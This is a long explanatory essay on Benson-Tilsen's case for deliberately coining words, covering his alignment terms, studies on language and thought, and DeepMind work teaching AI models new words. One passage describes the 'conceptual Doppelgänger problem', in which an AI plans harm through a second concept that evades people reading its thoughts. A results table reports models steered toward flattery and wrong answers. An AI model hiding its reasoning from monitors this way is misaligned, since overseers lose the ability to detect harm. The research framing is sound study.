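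He admits that "possibilizing" and "actualizing", which he tried as a contrasting pair, both failed. He found "possibilizing" technically right but clumsy. "Actualizing" seemed off, partly because people have overused it and partly because his idea was not very clear, a problem that better morphemes would not have fixed.

The other failure was a system of names for powers of ten, with exponents from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.1, or about a thousand names. He combined nine syllable beginnings with nine endings, and added extra vowels for multiples of ten. Five billion, about $10^{9.7}$, became "sproyp", and two thousand, about $10^{3.3}$, became "plohg". He says he "mysteriously" never found himself using them. The names were short and regular, but English speakers can already say "five billion", and the new syllables meant nothing until the user had memorised them. Whewell similarly complained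 that "alphode" and "betode" were arbitrary.

He says he had more failures but can't easily recall them. His own point about survivorship bias applies to this list, since the words he kept are the ones he remembers. The list doesn't show how often his method works.

### Four sets of terms from his alignment essays

His alignment essays are a better test, because he needed the words for an argument. *Gemini modeling*, which he completed in June 2022, takes its title from his term for modeling a thing by having another instance of it inside oneself. In the essay's example, Alice skips her usual Cheerios until she notices green bananas on the counter. An observer can explain this by supposing she inferred from the bananas that somebody had been shopping, so there must be Cheerios in the cupboard. The observer and Alice can both hold the belief "There are Cheerios in the cupboard", and it works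 in much the same way in each of them. Someone who predicts where a tree will fall is modeling differently, with only a representation of the tree's weight and shape and no part of a tree.

He tests the idea of gemini modeling on borderline cases, as his procedure recommends. He counts felling a similar tree to see where the first would fall as a kind of gemini modeling, and considers an automated theorem prover a grey area. He includes the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, then says he is not sure about it.

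The distinction seems worth a name, but this one has problems. "Gemini" is Latin for "twins", and he explains the idea as having a twin of the thing, so "twin modeling" would have been easier to understand. One reader urged him to rename it, saying that the metaphor was not very helpful and that talk of Google's Gemini models was already drowning it out. Google's Jeff Dean said in December 2023, in an explanation that *Google DeepMind Gemini* reproduces, that Google's name also referred to twins, because separate teams had begun working together. Benson-Tilsen could hardly have foreseen this, but "gemini model" now fails his requirement that a word should not be easy to confuse with another.

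*The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022) names a difficulty in reading an AI's thoughts to see whether it is planning harm. An observer might watch for the AI's concept of a coffee cup, but the AI might also have a conceptual Doppelgänger, a second concept that it can use for some of the same purposes. It could then plan how to move an object of a certain shape and density without using the first concept. A human example is a politician who has one idea of an issue for press conferences and another for making decisions. The term also fits the hidden knowledge that worried Rasha.

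"Doppelgänger" is memorable, and most English readers know it means a double, but the name draws attention to the easier version of the problem. A person's double looks like them, and Benson-Tilsen thinks an observer might find an obvious copy quite easily. The most worrying conceptual Doppelgängers are harder to find because they don't look like the original. They are partial, encrypted or spread through other skills. The name still communicated something, since a reader commenting on *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* applied it to offensive words, which people avoid by using a substitute that later comes to seem offensive too.

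*Endo-, dia-, para-, and ecto-systemic novelty*, from January 2023, classifies new understanding by how it fits into a mind:

- Endosystemic novelty fits in beside what is already there and works in the same way.
- Diasystemic novelty consists of many coordinated changes throughout the existing system.
- Parasystemic novelty forms a close-knit part that connects only loosely to the rest.
- Ectosystemic novelty is attached from outside, with hardly any integration.

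He later used the first two to explain lexicogenesis. Adding a word to English is endosystemic, while redesigning the language would be diasystemic. The set follows his advice to make related words by swapping one morpheme, and a reader who knows the Greek prefixes can work out all four. But he also gives "cross-cutting" as an alternative to "diasystemic", which most readers would find easier.

The terms were precise enough for Benson-Tilsen and a reader to disagree in the comments about how they apply to pidgins, the makeshift speech of people who have no common language. The reader thought a pidgin was itself parasystemic. Benson-Tilsen thought it was too unstable for that, and that it made the established languages parasystemic to each other. Whether the terms match real divisions is less certain. He describes them as overlapping regions rather than categories, and in *The voyage of novelty*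 he admits an "unrefinedness" in the distinction between endosystemic and diasystemic, because a single new concept can be either, depending on how the mind integrates it.

The most elaborate set comes from *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (June 2023), which is about what determines a mind's effects. A telopheme, or "goal-sayer", is the element that specifies those effects, as a utility function does in the simplest theories. A telophore, or "goal-bearer", is the smallest set of other elements needed to make that specification work as a goal. A utility function achieves nothing without other elements, such as some knowledge of the world. The telotect, or "goalmaker", is whatever builds both. Benson-Tilsen wanted these words because the phrase "put a goal into an agent" suggests that the agent already has a slot for one.

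He thinks "telopheme" is probably bad Greek. It also differs from "telophore" by only one syllable, which is a bigger drawback because a reader has to keep the two apart throughout the essay. A comment about goals such as democracy and freedom led him to concede that the concepts "don't really work" as he had set them out. When people value a process or a way of thinking for its own sake, the machinery that carries out the goal is partly what the goal is about. The words helped expose this mistake, but he no longer thinks the boundary between them is firm.

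He has reused several of these terms. *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* (2023), about whether a powerful mind would naturally be a coalition of smaller agents, uses "telophore", "telopheme", "diasystemic" and "ectosystemic". He explains "telophore" again there, and describes ectosystemic understanding as understanding "at arm's length", a phrase that is clear without the technical word. It is hard to find other people using his terms outside the comments on his own posts. Unfamiliar Greek can't fully explain this, because alignment researchers adopted "mesa-" in "mesa-optimizer" and "mesa-objective".

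### Enlarging the morphemicon

Benson-Tilsen calls the stock of morphemes available to a language or a group its morphemicon. He wants to make it more expressive, so that people can put a wider range of ideas into words more easily. Each new morpheme can combine with many existing ones. With 40 prefixes and 100 roots, a wordmaker can form 4,000 two-part words, and one more root adds another 40, though most of the combinations would be useless.

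One approach is to make more use of existing morphemes. English speakers meet "-fer" in "refer", "infer" and "confer" but no longer use it to make words. He thinks they could revive "-fer" and "se-" by using them until people recognise them as separate parts. Wordmakers can also shorten a morpheme so that it combines more easily, or extend its meaning by metaphor.

They can also take new ones from other languages, dialects or specialised vocabularies, or split them off existing words. Benson-Tilsen is interested in polysynthetic languages, which express in one word what English needs a sentence to say. He imagines English affixes for "origin", "equilibrium" or "derivative", and would like short forms for mathematical ideas such as "integral of".

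Knowing "contract" makes "attract" easy to interpret, but the first word to use an unfamiliar imported morpheme is harder because readers don't know any related words. They have to encounter several obscure words with the same morpheme before it helps them interpret new ones.

To help wordmakers find parts, he proposes a written morphemicon that would cover every meaning that any language has a morpheme for. People could search it by meaning, perhaps with a language model. A companion guide would use the history of sound changes to adapt morphemes from related languages so they sound right together. He has partly built one such tool, a program called radix, which draws family trees of related words by following entries in the online dictionary Wiktionary.

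## Disputes over whether deliberate coining helps

The case for building such tools depends on the claims that making words helps people form concepts and that people could get better at it together. Near the end of his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen answers 18 objections, replying "This might be right" to four of them.

### Whether words help people think

One objection is that Benson-Tilsen has cause and effect backwards. On this view, scientists end up with new words because they have found new things, so anyone who sets out to make words is copying a by-product of good science. It holds that the hard part is doing experiments, making predictions and working through ideas. Benson-Tilsen agrees that in many fields experiments achieve much more than thought alone. But he thinks experimenters need concepts to decide what to look for, and that some of the most important subjects need new ones.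 He calls word-making one bottleneck among many. To the claim that the hard part is the ideas, he replies that he thinks finding ideas and making words are related, which restates his hypothesis.

The objection has support from neuroscience. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence that some people lose most of their language to brain damage and can still reason, while others speak fluently although their reasoning is impaired. The researchers also argue that languages have features that help listeners understand a message despite noise or lapses of attention, which would be pointless in a tool for private thought. MIT News (2024) reports their conclusion that language is a powerful way to transmit knowledge and reflects the sophistication of human thinking, but does not give rise to it. Watumull replies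 in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, and does not refute the evidence from patients.

That evidence mostly concerns adults reasoning with concepts they already have. Benson-Tilsen could accept it and still say that those adults needed words to get the concepts. He argued roughly this in the comments, after a reader mentioned people who say they don't think in words. He replied that someone who solves a geometry problem by picturing it probably relies on concepts they have only because they had words. The reader then described a former colleague who had no inner monologue and found the idea of thinking in one's head weird. She was one of the most elaborate arguers the reader knew, and much of her job was mapping arguments. But she had learned to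 talk like everyone else, so her case doesn't refute him, and it is hard to see how any other adult's could.

People seem to have some concepts without words for them. *Influence of language on perception and concept formation* repeats the psychologist Steven Pinker's example of the ball of dust that collects under a bed, which many people recognise but have no name for. So words are not always necessary for having a concept, though they could still help.

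The best-known experiment on whether new words help is by Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007), in *Language is not Just for Talking*. Adults learned to sort pictures of imaginary aliens into two kinds, and found out after each answer whether they were right. Some also got a made-up name for each kind, which added nothing to what the feedback already revealed about the categories. Even so, people with names learned faster than people without them, and faster than people who got an extra cue that was not a word. If the result holds, a word can help someone learn a category even when nobody is using it to communicate.

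The finding that names speed up category learning may not hold. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, repeated the second of the two experiments online, with spoken or written names, and the people who received names did not learn faster. One failed replication in a different setting isn't conclusive. A computer model in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* (2020) suggests one reason results might vary. In the model, a name creates expectations about what kind of category to look for, which speed up learning if they fit the category and slow it down if they don't.

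Even the original result would only modestly support Benson-Tilsen. The experimenters had decided which aliens belonged together, and they corrected every mistake. Nobody can do that for someone working out what "corrigible" should mean, and a name that creates the wrong expectations could do harm for a long time before anyone noticed.

Benson-Tilsen also considers the objection that if a richer stock of morphemes improves thinking, speakers of polysynthetic languages should be unusually good at difficult thought. He doesn't predict that they are, because he imagines that their morphemes suit abstract subjects no better than those of other languages, and that the speakers are not much better at inventing new ones on the fly. If he is wrong about that, he says, he would expect them to be better at difficult thinking, other things being equal. This is one of the few places where he says what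 evidence would count against him, although other things are never equal between whole populations.

### Verbal overshadowing

Putting an experience or thought into words can also make the original harder to recall or use, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Benson-Tilsen notices something similar when he puts an incomplete thought into words. It often loses its subtleties and comes out clumsy and trite.

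The standard experiment, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, used a video of a bank robbery. Participants who described the robber afterwards were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than participants who had listed American states and capitals. In 2014, Alogna and colleagues reported two sets of replications by many laboratories, which confirmed the effect but showed that it depends heavily on timing. The difference was 4 points when participants wrote the description straight after the video, and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up.

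Benson-Tilsen replies that a new word should reduce overshadowing because it has no history, so people are less likely to assume it already captures the thing, and that someone who can make words quickly and precisely could "punch through" to what the old words obscure. The robbery experiments don't test this, since everyone used ordinary English. They also concern faces, which are hard to describe in any vocabulary, so the overshadowing may have come from describing them at all rather than from the particular words.

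Benson-Tilsen's own advice to make words self-documenting weakens the reply, because such words need familiar parts, and those parts keep associations from their earlier uses. A meaningless syllable would have the fewest associations but would also be the hardest to remember.

An objector could add that people are most prone to overshadowing at the edge of what they understand, where Benson-Tilsen most wants new words. He answers that nobody should be satisfied with a word for a muddled idea, and repeats his advice to start from examples and from sentences that need the word. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with his hope of catching half-formed ideas before they disappear, because nobody has had time to check those ideas against examples.

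### Whether useful words are missing

Some people object that English already has enough words, or too many. Benson-Tilsen replies that the number doesn't matter if the right ones are missing, and that words nobody needs will go unused. He accepts that rewriting a sentence in existing words is often good advice, but not for a science of something new. The objection that a word already exists for anything he might want to name is harder to answer, and he calls it a crux.

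Xu, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Word reuse and combination support efficient communication of emerging concepts*, studied how English, French and Finnish acquired names for new concepts over the past century. They compared giving an old word a new sense ("dish" for an antenna) with joining existing words ("birthday card"). Their English sample had 518 reused words and 2,828 compounds, and the French and Finnish samples had between 409 and 645 of each.

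They imagine a speaker who knows the new name talking to a listener who doesn't. The listener guesses the meaning from the existing senses of the word or its parts. A short name saves the speaker effort, and an informative one helps the listener guess correctly. The total cost of a set of names is proportional to

$$\sum_{(c,w)} p(c,w)\left[-\log_2 \hat{m}_w(c)+\beta\, l(w)\right].$$

Here $p(c,w)$ is how often the speaker uses word $w$ for concept $c$, $\hat{m}_w(c)$ is the probability the listener gives to $c$ on hearing $w$, $l(w)$ is the word's length, and $\beta$ sets how much length matters. In an invented example, a listener who hears "dish" gives the antenna a probability of 1/16, and one who hears "satellite dish" gives it 1/2. The longer name reduces the loss of information from 4 bits to 1 but adds nine letters, so it is worth using if $\beta$ is below 1/3.

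The researchers then compared the real names with near-synonyms, such as "strongbox" for "locker", and with random labels. The real names tended to balance length and clarity better than either. Literal names also did better than figurative ones, partly because the method relied on dictionary definitions and would not capture that a computer mouse looks like the animal.

This is a measurable form of the conflict between short and self-documenting words, which Benson-Tilsen left unresolved. It also suggests that ordinary speakers are already fairly good at resolving that conflict. But both strategies count as lexicogenesis by his definition, so the result doesn't show that people can do without new words. And Xu and colleagues considered only concepts that had ended up in a dictionary.

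Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *From sunblock to softblock*, studied where new words appear. They compared American books and articles from before and after 1990, and earlier and later tweets from a set of about 260 million posted from 2007 to 2021. From each set of older texts they built a map of meanings in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. They placed the new words on these maps and compared them with older words of similar length, frequency and meaning, pairing "e-mail" with "message", for example. They found counterparts for 557 new words in published writing and 231 on Twitter.

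In published writing, new words tended to appear in sparser parts of the map, where fewer words had similar meanings. They also tended to appear where the surrounding words were becoming more common, as happens when a subject grows in importance. On Twitter, new words also tended to fill gaps, but the evidence on growing subjects was mixed. One kind of map showed the opposite trend, perhaps because it grouped words by spelling. It put "smol" (a playful spelling of "small") near "smthin" rather than "cute". The older tweets also covered only four years, which made trends hard to measure.

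The finding about gaps is the better evidence for Benson-Tilsen, because it implies that the vocabulary of 1989 was incomplete. Yet people filled the gaps without a special craft, and mostly in simple ways. In published writing, 45% of the new words were compounds like "laptop", and 29% were made by adding an affix, such as the "-ness" in "wellness". Twitter users were more inventive and used many abbreviations, blends and odd spellings.

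Neither study can settle his crux. Both start from words that caught on with a large public, so they leave out ideas that people abandoned for want of a name or never wrote about. They also didn't measure whether anybody thought better once the word existed. Finding out would require following a group of specialists over time and recording what they struggled to say and what changed after they had a word for it.

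### What jargon costs

New words also burden everyone who has to learn them. Benson-Tilsen shares a worry, which he credits to Yulia Ponomarenko, that newcomers feel pressure to pick up a community's jargon and may adopt a word without its meaning. They can then produce the same sentences as everyone else, so neither they nor their listeners notice the mistake. He hopes newcomers will feel free not to pretend they understand, and recommends explaining words through concrete examples. But feeling free not to pretend would do little to help these newcomers, because they don't know that they have misunderstood.

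Benson-Tilsen has no solution to a related problem. People who coin their own words may insist on keeping them even when they are talking about the same thing, because each wants to preserve their own understanding of it. A craft that made coining easier could make this worse, because it would produce more words and people would be more attached to them.

There is some evidence that sharing a word brings people's concepts closer. In the experiments in *Mind Melds* (2024), participants who learned nonsense names for categories ended up with more similar ideas of those categories. The names told participants nothing new about the categories, and participants never used them to communicate. This supports settling on one word, but it doesn't show that the shared idea is a good one. A preparadigmatic field might also lose something if everyone's concepts became alike too early.

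Jargon may also drive readers away. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined 21,486 articles about caves, a subject that attracts researchers from several disciplines. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations. The study was observational, and part of the difference could arise because narrower subjects need more special terms and interest fewer people. The study also provides little evidence on whether the jargon helped the specialists who used it.

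Benson-Tilsen accepts that there is a tradeoff and suggests treating room for new words as a limited resource. He says anyone seriously trying to enter a field will learn the words it needs or make their own. That may be true of the most determined, but the cave study suggests that a paper also depends on readers from neighbouring fields who don't intend to join and can easily read something else. He adds that if the vocabulary is too hard to learn, that is a reason to make better words that each convey more of what matters, though it would also be a reason to make fewer words.

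### Whether there is a craft to share

Some people doubt that there is any skill to develop in coining words. They argue that someone who needs a word can use a rough phrase like "strong agency", carry on thinking, and replace it later if necessary. Benson-Tilsen says this matches only some of his experience. Rough phrases often confuse listeners and are hard to remember, and he has often had to do without a good word or work hard to find one. He answers the suggestion that word-making is just a jumble of morphemes and metaphors by saying that he feels like a beginner at it and that linguists know a great deal he doesn't.

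Benson-Tilsen's imagined critic then accuses him of a motte and bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged on a bolder one. The critic argues that people could benefit from helping each other find words even if there were no general skill to learn. Benson-Tilsen answers "Fair enough" and concedes that the case for shared effort is more solid than the case for a shared craft.

Some people clearly want help finding words. Benson-Tilsen links to more than 20 requests for words from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. He also reports that Elizabeth Garrett or her friends coined "bumfle", which means buying something because it is worth the whole price to you, then inviting others who benefit to chip in. For example, someone might bumfle a fan for a shared room. The word fills a gap, and its makers don't seem to have needed a method to coin it.

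For more organised work, Benson-Tilsen set up a group on the chat service Zulip, and later edited the essay to send readers to a Discord server instead. He wanted people to post requests for words, notice when several people needed the same word, and offer metaphors or morphemes that others wouldn't think of. They could also describe their attempts, including the failures, which would help show whether the skill improves with practice.

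In the comments on the essay, one reader said it had inspired them to try naming something they had repeatedly failed to communicate, and offered "oobleck-boundaries". Oobleck is a mixture of cornflour and water that flows when handled gently and stiffens under force. An oobleck-boundary is similarly soft until somebody pushes too hard. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had once written himself a note reading "mind as oobleck", about how an idea can become more definite when someone tests it. They used the metaphor slightly differently but had arrived at it separately, which suggests that it is a natural one.

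Another reader helped him look for pronouns that could distinguish two groups, pointing him to languages with additional grammatical persons and to the constructed language Lojban. The same reader was surprised that he hadn't mentioned dath ilan, a fictional world of Yudkowsky's whose people have put great effort into improving their language. In these exchanges people pooled what they knew, as he had hoped, but none of them passed on a technique that would make later words easier to find.

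People have continued to link to the essay on LessWrong, which lists one later post, *The Ease Disease* (November 2025), and five comments written between June 2024 and May 2026 in discussions of subjects including note-taking software and communication with orcas. These links don't show that anyone has adopted the essay's methods.

### New words for AI models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, of Google DeepMind, have since made a similar case for new words between people and machines in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They start from the premise that people and AI models divide up the world differently. If researchers call something in a model "sentiment", they may assume it matches the human idea, whereas a new word would remind them that it might not. They also answer the objection that existing words are enough. A long description might express any concept, they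 argue, but people without the word "house" could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

One of their examples suggests the opposite. In work they cite, four chess grandmasters, all world champions of some kind, learned new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by studying positions, and nobody had to name the concepts first.

Hewitt and colleagues teach a model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and using it in requests paired with examples of good and bad answers. Training adjusts only the string of numbers that represents the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. In one test, a model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within 10 tries 69% of the time, but the model kept choosing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding it after 100 tries. A new word for variety made the model's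 guesses much more diverse and greatly improved its chances.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. They trained a new word for each concept on 700 questions with three sample answers each, then tested it on 100 other questions. They also asked the model what each word meant, had a second model condense its answers into an English description, and used that description in place of the word. Finally, they tried single-word synonyms that the model had suggested.

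The percentages below show how far each approach moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. A figure above 100% means that the model went further than the examples did.

| Intended effect | New word | English description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
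| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words and most of the descriptions worked well, while single existing words did much worse. So for simple concepts, existing English was nearly enough if the researchers could use as many words as they liked.

The new words had a clearer advantage in a harder test. Gemma had to give answers that were more probable than a reference answer according to Gemini, a stronger model. This quality has no obvious English name. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with a new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. The word could also be combined with others. When answers had to be short, full of numbers and probable, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure, against 0.39 for examples. When answers only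 had to be short and full of numbers, the examples did slightly better.

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". For example, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a version of Gemini from 37 sentences to 4. Like Ponomarenko's newcomers, a person and a model can use the same word successfully without meaning the same thing by it.

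These experiments are better evidence that a new word can express a concept than that there is a skill to making one. The model learned each word from hundreds of examples, so it made no difference whether the word was short, memorable or well formed from Greek roots. The researchers also needed a way to identify good examples before they could begin, and nobody can yet do that reliably for the concepts Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment lacks.
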